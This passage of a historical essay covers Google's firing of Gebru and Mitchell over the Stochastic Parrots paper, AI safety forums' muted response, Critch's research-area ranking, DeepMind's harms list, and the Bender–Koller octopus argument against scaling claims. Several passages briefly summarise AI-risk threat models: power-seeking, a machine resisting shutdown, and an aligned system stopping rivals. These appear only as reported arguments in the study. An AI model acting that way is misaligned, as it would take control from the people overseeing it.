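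Dean's complaint about missing research had more merit, though people don't normally lose their jobs over such omissions. Bender answered that the paper cited 128 works, far more than most conference papers, and that nobody had given her Google co-authors a chance to consider adding more. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft did cite some work on cheaper models and on measuring bias, but argued that it cited too little of it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review.

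The paper's best-known energy figure turned out to be far too high, but Dean and his colleagues published the correction only in April 2021, so Gebru could not have cited it in October 2020. A referee who spotted the problem would have asked for a revision, which Gebru repeatedly offered to make. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper.

### The open letter

Gebru's supporters at Google and elsewhere published an open letter accusing the company of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing". They asked Dean and the others involved to explain their decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and asked Google Research for an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". The number of signatures rose quickly, according to successive counts by the Colorado public radio station KUNC (2020), Kahn (2020) in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black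 A.I. researcher*, Vice and MIT Technology Review (2020).

| When | Google employees | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December, evening | more than 200 | about the same | KUNC |
| 4 December, mid-morning in California | nearly 600 | about 800 | Kahn |
| Soon afterwards | more than 1,400 | 1,900 | MIT Technology Review |
| Week of 7 December | 2,040 | 2,658 | Vice |
| 15 December | more than 2,600 | 4,300 | MIT Technology Review |

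According to the BBC, the signatories included staff of Microsoft, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix. Academics such as the Stanford language researcher Dan Jurafsky also signed, as did several scientists at DeepMind. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that "if we can't talk freely about the ethical challenges posed by AI systems", nobody would ever build ethical ones. DeepMind also employed AI safety researchers, but they were not necessarily among the signatories.

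Within a week, some computer scientists outside Google went further than signing and refused to review its AI papers for conferences, according to VentureBeat (2020). FAccT's organisers later removed Google from their list of sponsors. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

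On 16 December the Ethical AI team sent Pichai a letter with its own demands. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) saw a copy and described it in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her, and Kacholia to stop managing the team. It also insisted that its research be free to "contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

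### Mitchell's dismissal and the new management

Mitchell stayed at Google for another eleven weeks. VentureBeat reported that she told the company in an email that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". She believed racism and sexism were behind the firing, and she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had made about incidents of discrimination. On 20 January 2021 Google said she had set off a security system and that it had suspended her access.

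Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. It told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that a review had confirmed several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. When Google first locked her out, the newly formed Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, had said it was concerned about retaliation.

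Both accounts can be true. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg, in *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, that Mitchell had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. Many employers would treat that as a serious security breach, and someone preparing a discrimination complaint might think it necessary. Google's statement did not identify the documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether she took anything beyond her own correspondence. Neither side claimed that the paper was the reason for her dismissal.

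Google had announced new management for the team the day before. Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, took charge of a new centre for responsible AI, which would coordinate work on fairness and bias among ten Google teams, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. Croak, one of Google's most senior Black executives, had helped develop voice calls over the internet. She had never worked directly on AI ethics, though she had sat on the internal panel that reviewed sensitive technology. In the autumn she had told Gebru that the paper sounded interesting and asked for a copy.

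Fortune (2021) reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers, which met one of their requests. But Croak reported to Dean, and Google did not bring Gebru back. The team first learned of the change from the press, and one member, Alex Hanna, complained of "zero accountability" for the previous three months.

Dean wrote to staff on the day of Mitchell's dismissal that Google had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, that the company should have handled her departure "with more sensitivity", and that he was sorry. He did not apologise to Gebru directly, and Google did not release the findings. It promised to tie part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals, hire more staff to work on employee retention, and review "sensitive" departures more carefully. Google has since abandoned its diversity hiring goals, according to TechRepublic's *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion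 Hiring Goals*.

David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned publicly over Gebru's treatment. Samy Bengio resigned on 6 April after 14 years and went to Apple. Gebru said he had been "horrified" by the way Google forced her out, and her former team regarded him as their main ally. He did not answer Bloomberg's questions, so the evidence linking his resignation to the two dismissals is the timing and what other people said about him.

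### Google's control over critical research

The best evidence that Google could alter or stop its researchers' papers comes from papers unrelated to Gebru. Three weeks after she left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to show its technology in a bad light. The sensitive topics included the oil industry, China, self-driving cars and bias in Google's own services, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation software, but added that they need not hide real difficulties.

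After Gebru's departure, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in an internal email that the company's lawyers had rewritten a paper about large language models. He wrote that they had played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's technology, and he compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". Gebru's quarrels with management cannot explain these changes, because the paper was other people's work.

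The Ethical AI team had some influence. Google's cloud division adopted its Model Cards, short public notes on where a program works well and where it fails. The team also helped persuade Google to sell only a limited face recognition service, while Microsoft and Amazon sold broader ones. Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her co-authors. Resistance seems to have depended on the subject. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". The Stochastic Parrots paper mentioned Google's BERT more than a dozen times, and BERT helped run a search engine that had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter.

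Google had authority only over its own employees. Emily Bender was a tenured professor at the University of Washington, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 without Google's consent. The paper lists Gebru under her own name and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and omits the names of the other three Google authors.

It is much harder to say why Google got rid of Gebru so abruptly. More than a dozen current and former employees and academics told Bloomberg about two years of conflict before the paper existed. In late 2018 Gebru and a colleague reported that a researcher in Dean's division had been accused of sexual harassment at another institution. Dean then put the man in charge of a major project, and fired him the following July for "leadership issues". When the man threatened to sue, Google's lawyers suggested that the women who had reported him hire their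 own counsel. In 2020 months of legal argument held up a plan to test whether self-driving cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well.

In the summer of 2020, before Gebru began the paper, a male colleague posted an enthusiastic message on an internal mailing list about a new program that wrote text. Gebru warned in reply that such programs could produce racist and sexist language. Other researchers carried on as if she had not written. She accused them of ignoring her, and the argument about language models became an argument about how men at Google treated women.

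Kacholia demanded the retraction twelve days before Gebru set her conditions or wrote to the mailing list, so neither email can have caused the demand. Someone at Google objected to the paper. But Gebru's conditions gave Kacholia the opportunity to end her employment, and the misconduct Kacholia cited was the email about diversity. The episode is good evidence that Google would block a paper critical of its technology, and weaker evidence that it would fire a researcher for writing one. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome "was just about this paper". Other employees suspected that teams closer to Google's products resented the paper as an intrusion on their territory. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why, and Dean declined to be interviewed by Bloomberg.

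Google changed how it reviews research. Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reported that managers were trying out a questionnaire to judge each project's risk. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, so research like Gebru's would face closer checks.

In May 2021 Google announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant. By then Gebru was raising money for a research institute that would not depend on technology companies.

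## How AI safety researchers responded in 2020 and 2021

On 4 December 2020, two days after Timnit Gebru lost her job, MIT Technology Review published a detailed account of the Stochastic Parrots paper. AI safety researchers could therefore have known its main arguments three months before the FAccT conference. Very few of them wrote about the paper or the dismissals on their usual forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

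### A Google employee's post on LessWrong

On 19 February 2021, the day Google fired Margaret Mitchell, a Google employee posted *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* on LessWrong. The employee had been thinking about the affair since Gebru's departure eleven weeks earlier and wrote that "still no one has actually written about it", apart from the employee's own tweets.

The writer did not greatly admire Gebru's research. The writer considered climate change a low ethical priority for AI, because AI's benefits might outweigh the energy it used and carbon capture might cancel the emissions. The writer valued the dismissed researchers' work about as much as most of the everyday work at Google. One part of the energy argument did seem important to the writer. If progress keeps requiring more computing power, only organisations willing to impose large burdens on everyone else will get to decide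 what AI is like. The writer called this the central point and promised to return to it, but most of the post instead discusses who inside a company could make it choose a safe method over a faster one.

The argument assumes that alignment has a price. An aligned system will take longer to build or score lower on some measure, and a manager with a deadline will object. An engineer who asks for two weeks may be told to finish tomorrow or see a colleague get the job. The rest follows in steps, to which the writer attached rough probabilities:

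1. AI improves greatly with more computing power (more than 99% confident).
2. Large organisations, such as Google or the US government, can buy much more of it than small ones (95%).
3. A few large projects will therefore be able to build artificial general intelligence some 1.5 to 10 years before many small groups can.
4. Once a small group can build it for less than a software engineer's annual salary, somebody will build a misaligned one by accident. The chance is 10% within two years, 50% within ten and about 80% within thirty.
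5. Building an aligned system will take between two weeks and five years longer than building the first system of any kind.
6. A large project must therefore adopt an alignment method quickly or it will lose its head start.
7. An ethics team could get the method adopted between six months and ten years sooner than any other team. It would also be far likelier to try (at least 80%, against about 30%).

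In a bad case, the large project has a head start of 1.5 years and a small group makes its fatal mistake two years after that. The large project then has 3.5 years for work that might take five, and every month it spends persuading managers leaves less time for that work. This makes it important to have a team that already follows alignment research, has worked on the company's real projects, and has enough authority that other teams do what it asks.

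The writer had hoped that Google's Ethical AI team would become this team. The hope was that Google would keep it to avoid bad publicity or to find overlooked sources of profit, some members would follow safety research and persuade the rest, and the team would then persuade the company. The writer considered the dismissals "a direct refutation" of the hope that the team could persuade the company, because Google had retaliated when Gebru and Mitchell tried to change things outside their own team. Google had also put up with nearly three months of bad press, so concern for its reputation was not protecting the team either. The writer trusted Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and the American and Chinese governments even less, and despaired at losing what had seemed the most likely route to a very good future.

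The alternatives were not very promising. Alignment might turn out to be easy. Governments might create ethics teams, or the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind might arrange something in private. Legislation or pressure from the new Alphabet Workers Union might change Google, though the writer was uncomfortable with the kind of effort union work would take.

This gave safety researchers a serious reason to care about the dismissals, even if they disagreed with the Stochastic Parrots paper. But "refutation" is too strong a word. The Ethical AI team had already won some changes at Google, such as the limits on its face recognition service. It failed when its work came close to search and advertising, though an alignment method that slowed the company's best models would come just as close. The post also doesn't show that anyone on the team followed alignment research. Google's parent company already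 employed people at DeepMind who did, and they were a more obvious route for an alignment method than Gebru's group.

In the comments, the writer added that the argument would hold even if both dismissals were completely justified. That is true of the general claim that somebody needs the power to impose a safe method, but not of the claim about Google. If Mitchell was fired only for copying confidential files, her dismissal is not evidence of how Google treats employees who ask for safer models.

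### The replies on LessWrong

Readers voted the post down. One of them found the argument helpful and could not understand the downvotes. Another said that the events had nothing to do with alignment and were "the focus of a current battle in the culture war". The post's writer thanked this commenter for making sense of the reaction. After reading a discussion on Reddit, the writer concluded that people were keeping quiet because they feared others would take their words as political. The writer added that nobody seemed to be discussing the argument about how alignment would reach a company's products.

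The writer proposed restating the argument with less about the events and people involved. One reader regretted this because a more abstract version might leave out relevant facts, such as how well AI ethics researchers like Gebru would get on with AI safety researchers like Paul Christiano, a leading figure in alignment. This reader thought that in principle they ought to get on well, because preventing a credit-scoring program from being racist should require only some of the skills needed to prevent a far more powerful system from destroying everything of value.

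A Microsoft employee who did not work on AI disagreed, saying that Microsoft's leaders worried that AI would be biased or make mistakes, while LessWrong's members worried that it would be too good at pursuing the wrong goal. The commenter called these "mostly opposite concerns" and saw no particular reason for an ethics team to press for alignment. The writer answered that mistakes are alignment failures too, because either the designers set the wrong objective or the system learned a different one. The writer considered the failure to see this "perhaps the biggest single problem" in both fields. Much later, another reader asked whether this was smuggling LessWrong's fears into companies under the heading of mistakes.

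The safety community had already encountered the writer's view. In January 2020 Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) had introduced LessWrong's wider readership to *Human Compatible*, a book on AI safety by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell attributed algorithmic bias and the failures of Facebook and self-driving cars to systems optimising one easily described quantity instead of everything people care about, and argued that superintelligent systems would have the same problem. Ethics and safety researchers may still need different remedies, since better photographs of darker-skinned women would improve a face analysis program but do nothing about a machine that resists being switched off. But both would need somebody with the power to hold back a product, which was the subject of the post.

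Another commenter doubted that any ethics team could help, because people who knew they were building artificial general intelligence would keep it secret. The commenter argued that, to be of lasting use, the first aligned system would have to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one, which would come close to conquering the world. People would also fight fiercely over whose values it should have. A team that did not realise what it was building would be no safer, since it might use a perfect alignment method to give the system the goal of keeping people interested in advertisements. This is an argument against relying on the writer's plan at any company, even if Google had kept Gebru.

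Some of the other replies were about whether to have the conversation at all. One commenter warned that further discussion on LessWrong might antagonise "various camps interested in AI", but wanted a strong justification before avoiding a subject so relevant to the site's purpose. Another had already learned from the paper everything that seemed useful for AI governance. This commenter saw the rest as corporate politics and culture war inside a company that outsiders could barely see into, and felt unable to do anything about it: "So I take a deep breath and avert my eyes."

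### A call for a slowdown on the Effective Altruism Forum

After both dismissals, a YouTube video-maker who was working on the ethics of recommendation algorithms posted *Google's ethics is alarming* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author argued that Google was building models at least six times larger than OpenAI's while going after employees who raised concerns about them, and that it would probably deploy the models worldwide with no outside audit. The author called this a worst case for the governance of AI safety, wanted far more social and legal pressure "to slow down the race", and complained that even effective altruists neglected the issue. The post linked to two others on the forum, so the affair did receive some attention there.

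This is the clearest example from the period of someone asking the safety community for something close to what Bender and colleagues demanded. Such a demand was unusual. Häggström recalls that talk of slowing AI down was more or less taboo among safety researchers until 2022 because they were afraid of looking like Luddites.

The replies were mostly about accuracy and manners, and none discussed whether Google should slow down. One commenter, who did not want to take sides, thought the video should have mentioned Google's complaint about missing research, Gebru's email telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, and the allegation that Mitchell had shared company correspondence. Another found the video sensationalist and objected that it stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru. These were fair requests for Google's side of the story. A third wanted Google's researchers to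 feel free to expose ethical problems, but doubted that the founders of the ethics team were the right people to do it, because one of them had sworn at somebody who asked a question about political violence. Someone then supplied the question, which had accused the researcher of favouring mob violence "as long as it comes from the left".

### Yudkowsky on AI ethics

Some years earlier, a computer scientist at Cornell had written with pleasure about the university's new course on the ethical challenges of AI and the large audience for a visiting labour economist. In a reply reproduced in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, predicted that such discussions would do more harm than good and would be "a cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical questions that decide whether things turn out well. He wrote that the ethics of building bridges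 is not to let them fall down and kill people. AI ethics researchers later complained that AI safety, too, took attention from what mattered.

On 28 December 2020, less than four weeks after Gebru lost her job, Yudkowsky posted a tweet beginning "Is somebody in 'AI ethics' Terribly Concerned about". The quotation marks and capital letters are plainly mocking. Häggström cites the tweet as an example of "the occasional snide remark" and does not connect it with the events at Google, so it is evidence of Yudkowsky's opinion of the field but not of the dismissals.

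Häggström found that the calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected the two communities to be equally rude about each other. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about the work of ethics researchers, only about being told to stop talking about AI catastrophe. He belongs mainly to the safety side, and most of his examples date from 2023 and 2024, after the quarrel had become much louder. Still, his finding fits the two forum threads, where the most common attitude to the ethics researchers' work was a lack of interest and open contempt was rare.

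### Andrew Critch's ranking of research areas

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took ethics research much more seriously. On 19 November 2020, coincidentally the day Google told Gebru to withdraw her paper, he published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), a long essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong. He scored ten research areas out of ten for how much further work in them might help prevent AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction, and also scored them for how neglected they were. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

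| Research area | Helps to prevent extinction | Neglected in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does) | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice (using algorithms to make group decisions) | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 |
| Interaction between people and robots | 6 | 4 |
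| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of decision-making) | 3 | 8 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 4 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 |

Critch ranked side effects, robustness to unfamiliar conditions and preference learning below fairness and accountability, the central subjects of the FAccT conference. This order is surprising from a safety researcher, because the first two topics come from the 2016 list of safety problems by Amodei and colleagues, and OpenAI and DeepMind had used preference learning to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

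Part of his reason was that companies cannot sell unreliable products, so they will pay for robustness whether or not safety researchers work on it. He also thought alignment research concentrated too much on one person instructing one machine. Extinction could come from many institutions using many AI systems at once, even if each system obeyed its owner.

The other part concerned politics. Critch used the term "governance demand" for public pressure on technology companies, for instance to make AI fair or to prevent it from causing extinction. Companies find such a demand harder to refuse once researchers have published a workable way to meet it. He therefore thought fairness research helped establish that society may demand things of AI companies at all, although few fairness researchers had extinction in mind.

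Critch compared the accountability of technology companies with that of drug companies. A drug company needs official certification before it may create synthetic viruses, and it must follow set safety procedures and let outsiders audit it. Nobody would simply trust its promise not to release a virus. A technology company, however, could develop an extremely dangerous AI system in private, with no public rules on how to handle it. Critch thought Europe's data protection law was a good beginning, but that society would eventually need rules for computing power as well, because DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had become better than any human without using human data. He hoped that researchers who studied unaccountable AI products would start to see the companies themselves as unaccountable.

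Less than two weeks later, Gebru asked Google who had reviewed her paper and how, and Google ended her employment. Critch had already published a safety argument for taking her side. His essay drew 37 comments, including several from Paul Christiano, and LessWrong later included it in its best posts of 2020. Some safety researchers disputed Critch's ranking of research areas because they were less confident than he was that companies would solve preference learning and robustness for their own profit. They were willing to argue at length about the value of fairness and accountability research.

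### Public support for Gebru

Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind philosopher who had written about alignment and so belonged to both fields, defended Gebru on Twitter in December 2020. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, also supported her. According to *Google AI's ethics crisis*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed that month, Clark had given Gebru feedback on the paper and had pointed out how hard such research is for anyone without a large company's resources. About a week later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to all staff to apologise that Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at Google. Dynamically Typed's *Google AI ethics crisis updates* listed a tweet by Clark among the unfavourable responses.

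On 14 October 2020, a week after Gebru submitted her paper for internal review, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met to discuss large language models. Clark also co-wrote the report on the meeting, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), which came out the following February. So people at OpenAI were discussing the social effects of these models with outsiders before the dispute at Google became public.

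### DeepMind's list of harms

The most substantial response from people close to AI safety came from DeepMind in December 2021. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks under six headings: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from chatbots that seem human, and a group covering automation, unequal access and the environment. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Unequal access to the benefits, for example, was well documented, while damage to jobs and artists' incomes was only anticipated.

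The 23 authors came from both communities. They included Gabriel, the safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton, and Abeba Birhane, a critic of bias in AI. They worked from the autumn of 2020 to the following summer, throughout the crisis at Google, DeepMind's sister company. They cited Bender and colleagues several times and agreed with them about documenting training text and about people's trust in software that sounds human. They also warned that making training more energy-efficient may simply encourage companies to build larger models.

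Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless left out the most contentious parts of the Stochastic Parrots paper. They covered only the harms of operating language models, which excluded the environmental impact of training them. They did not list misdirected research effort as a risk or ask anyone to stop making models larger. They believed every harm they described had "feasible paths to mitigation", such as better data, technical fixes, regulation or limited release. They also warned that fixing one harm can worsen another, since methods that reduce toxic language had made models worse at handling the language of marginalised groups.

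The paper also excluded the main concerns of AI safety, including superintelligence and anything that depended on capabilities several years away. It referred readers to other work on long-term risks, including a paper by Kenton. A single team could thus draw on both literatures, but only by setting aside the largest claim of each. The text does not show whether the team disagreed with a slowdown or thought that a company laboratory could not publish a call for one.

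Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the 23, later studied relations between the communities with Bálint Gyevnár. Among these relations, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) distinguishes radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Critch's essay is a good example of bridging, and the commenter who looked away is a good example of disengagement.

### What silence on the forums can show

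Few people worked on AI safety in 2020, and most news about technology companies drew no essay on LessWrong, so the small number of posts about Gebru would mean little on its own. The response to Critch's essay makes that number more significant, because it shows that the forum's regular members were active that winter and had strong opinions about fairness and accountability. When a Google employee connected the same subjects with a current dispute, readers downvoted the post and discussed whether it belonged on the site.

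The reason for the silence is still unclear. Silence is good evidence of indifference only if people who cared would have spoken, and the replies suggest that many would not have. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of safety researchers who did not care about the dismissals would have written nothing, and that 80% of those who did care would also have written nothing because they were busy or afraid. A researcher's silence would then raise the odds that they did not care by only an eighth. Anonymous downvotes are also ambiguous, because a reader may have disliked the topic, the reasoning or Gebru.

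The fear extended beyond LessWrong. In a reading-group note dated 14 February 2021, one writer called the criticisms in the paper by Bender and colleagues very well founded and thought many researchers were afraid to face them directly. The writer declined to comment on Gebru's departure for lack of first-hand knowledge.

A search of the forums also misses some of the conversation. Clark read a draft of the paper before it was publicly known and expressed his support on Twitter. The Google employee had tweeted for weeks before writing the post, and one person who replied to it suggested asking for comments in private. Authors can delete what they have written. *Views on AI aren't binary*, a study of the conflict by Bristow and colleagues, withholds some of its references, partly to protect the individuals concerned.

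## Opposite beliefs about what larger models would become

Besides fear of controversy, a disagreement about language models may explain the silence on the forums. Emily Bender and her co-authors thought companies were overselling programs that did not understand language. Many AI safety researchers feared the same programs because they expected larger versions to be more capable. A reader who already shared that fear could easily conclude that the Stochastic Parrots paper had missed the danger.

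### Why Bender and Koller thought text could not teach meaning

According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, Bender's view took shape in 2018 during a long Twitter argument sometimes called the Semantics Megathread. She developed it with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They presented the paper in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won an award.

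By form they meant anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning connects form to something outside language, and they defined it as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand is to work out i from e. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to connect the words with a window and with a speaker who wants it open. A language model's training text contains a huge number of expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller concluded that this gives the model too little information to learn M, and that more text of the same kind won't help.

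They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O does well at small talk, which mainly requires coherent replies. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it remembers how B replied to similar messages and answers, "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied only because she assumes that somebody has understood her. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has no earlier reply it can reuse, so A would discover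 that it doesn't understand her, if she survived the bear.

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the question as a scene with a survival expert, one of GPT-2's continuations had the expert recommend punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals", and its continuations included seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

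They backed the story with evidence that children do not learn a language merely by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings show how people learn, but they are weaker evidence about machines, which read far more text than any child hears and may learn differently.

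### A definition and a forecast

Part of the argument depends on how one defines meaning. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system trained only on language has no access to it. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, accepted this reasoning under some common definitions, but pointed out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that it doesn't predict how well a model will do on tasks carried out entirely in words. A translation program might build a detailed internal model of the world from text and use it for every sentence, and under this definition it would still be working without meaning.

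Bowman was a little generous to the paper, because the octopus story does include a prediction about behaviour. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules in books. He assumed that the answers would be perfect but denied that the person understood them. Bender and Koller expected the octopus's answers to go wrong, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". The bear and the sum are examples of such tests.

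Bender and Koller's forecast about arithmetic had already failed by the time they presented their paper. In May 2020 Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition in their test right, and about 80% of three-digit additions, after seeing some worked examples. Bender and Koller had argued that, in general, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence. But Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 must have learned something closer to a method.

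Bender and Koller had also conceded more than they seemed to think. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, short programs that check whether an input produces the right output, so a model could learn some of what code does by reading it. Bender and Koller agreed, provided that a human developer had equipped the model to recognise and interpret the tests. Yet ordinary writing is full of similar clues, since novels and repair manuals record what people wanted, what they said and what happened next. Text gives only indirect evidence about the world, but nobody had shown that this evidence was too weak to be useful.

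Their argument did not cover every system built on a language model. They excluded models given further training on other tasks, and thought a model might learn some meaning if its text came with photographs or with information about whether a conversation had succeeded. Later writers often left out these limits. Bowman listed several who cited the paper as if it had shown a defect in how particular models performed.

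### Scaling as a reason for fear

While Bender and Koller were arguing that the field might not be progressing toward language understanding, OpenAI had already measured how steadily language models improved with scale. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends in loss, or prediction error, some of which held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Safety researchers saw trends this regular as a forecast of how larger models would perform. GPT-3 then proved able to pick up tasks from a few examples, an ability no one at OpenAI had designed into it.

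The worry is that existing methods might produce a system more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. Companies can build models with lower loss by buying more computing power, and lower loss seems to bring new abilities that nobody can predict. According to Bowman, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in particular had drawn AI risk researchers towards language models, and one foundation alone had put more than $200 million into their field. Even so, he saw little contact between them and researchers in natural language processing (NLP).

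He therefore summarised the risk literature for his NLP colleagues. He repeated the arguments about subtly wrong objectives and the pursuit of power, and added that even a system that only answers questions in text could be dangerous for the same reasons. He also relayed the concern that whoever first builds a highly capable system could become too rich and powerful to be held to account. Another concern was that dangerous flaws would be hard to spot because people cannot read a neural network's reasoning directly, while buyers would be tempted by useful systems before anyone had shown them to be safe.

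Bowman considered none of these arguments conclusive, though he knew of no easy way to refute them. The argument about unaccountable developers does not assume that machines will resist control, and AI ethics researchers could have accepted it with few changes.

The weakest step in the inference is from loss to abilities. Loss is an average over very many predictions, and Bowman noted in 2021 that the successes in forecasting were mostly about loss, not anything easier to interpret. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) confirms this gap, showing that as models grow, their accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and declines on still others. Hu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the records of publicly available models. Its average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual kind of formula.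 Abilities are therefore partly predictable, but no one could have used the smooth curves of 2020 to predict which tasks GPT-3's successors would master.

The statistics of the text help explain the regularity of the curves. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how steeply loss falls with more training text from two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two words (or pieces of words) fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next word shrinks as the reader sees more of the preceding passage. Their formula had no constants to adjust, and it matched the results for two families of models on two collections of text. Safety researchers had good grounds for expecting the loss to keep falling. But the steepness of the curve depends on patterns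 in written form, which is what Bender and Koller said the models learned, and it implies nothing about whether a model understands or obeys.

### Bowman's warning about understating what models can do

Bowman wrote mainly about underclaiming, his word for describing AI systems as less capable than they are. He thought researchers did it partly to resist hype, which he also considered harmful. He drew his evidence from the researchers' citations.

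One popular example was a 2017 study that added misleading text to a reading comprehension test. The best system in that study scored 81 on the original test and 39 on a harder version. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, but researchers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at Google's BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

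Bowman applied the same criticism to the Stochastic Parrots paper. Bender and colleagues had cited low scores on specially filtered tests as evidence that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models. However good a program is, it will score zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong. The questions in the tests they cited were selected using weaker programs, so the distortion was less extreme, but Bowman thought the scores were still weak evidence of how much a model could do. Bender and Koller's definition supports the paper's conclusion about understanding better than these scores do.

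Bowman saw two dangers in underclaiming. The first was that it could weaken warnings about present harms. A company often finds a biased system useful, while other people suffer the bias. If researchers tell the company's managers that the system does not understand language, when the managers can see it working, they may stop listening before they hear about the bias. The second danger was that governments and researchers would fail to prepare for much more capable systems if experts kept assuring them that progress was an illusion.

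The point about credibility is plausible, but Bowman offered no evidence of how managers respond. The right emphasis probably depends on the audience. The Israeli police officers who trusted Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" needed to hear that fluent software makes mistakes, but a Google executive whose search engine had improved because of BERT was unlikely to be persuaded by the claim that BERT understood nothing.

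Bowman still took the concerns of AI ethics seriously. He wrote that there was no reason to believe larger scale would cure bias, and that companies were deploying biased systems anyway. If the fears about advanced AI were justified, he wanted NLP researchers to put interpretability, control and evaluation ahead of scaling, and to press for better oversight and regulation of large-scale research. His belief that scaling worked led him to recommendations close to those of Bender and colleagues.

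### What language researchers believed in 2022

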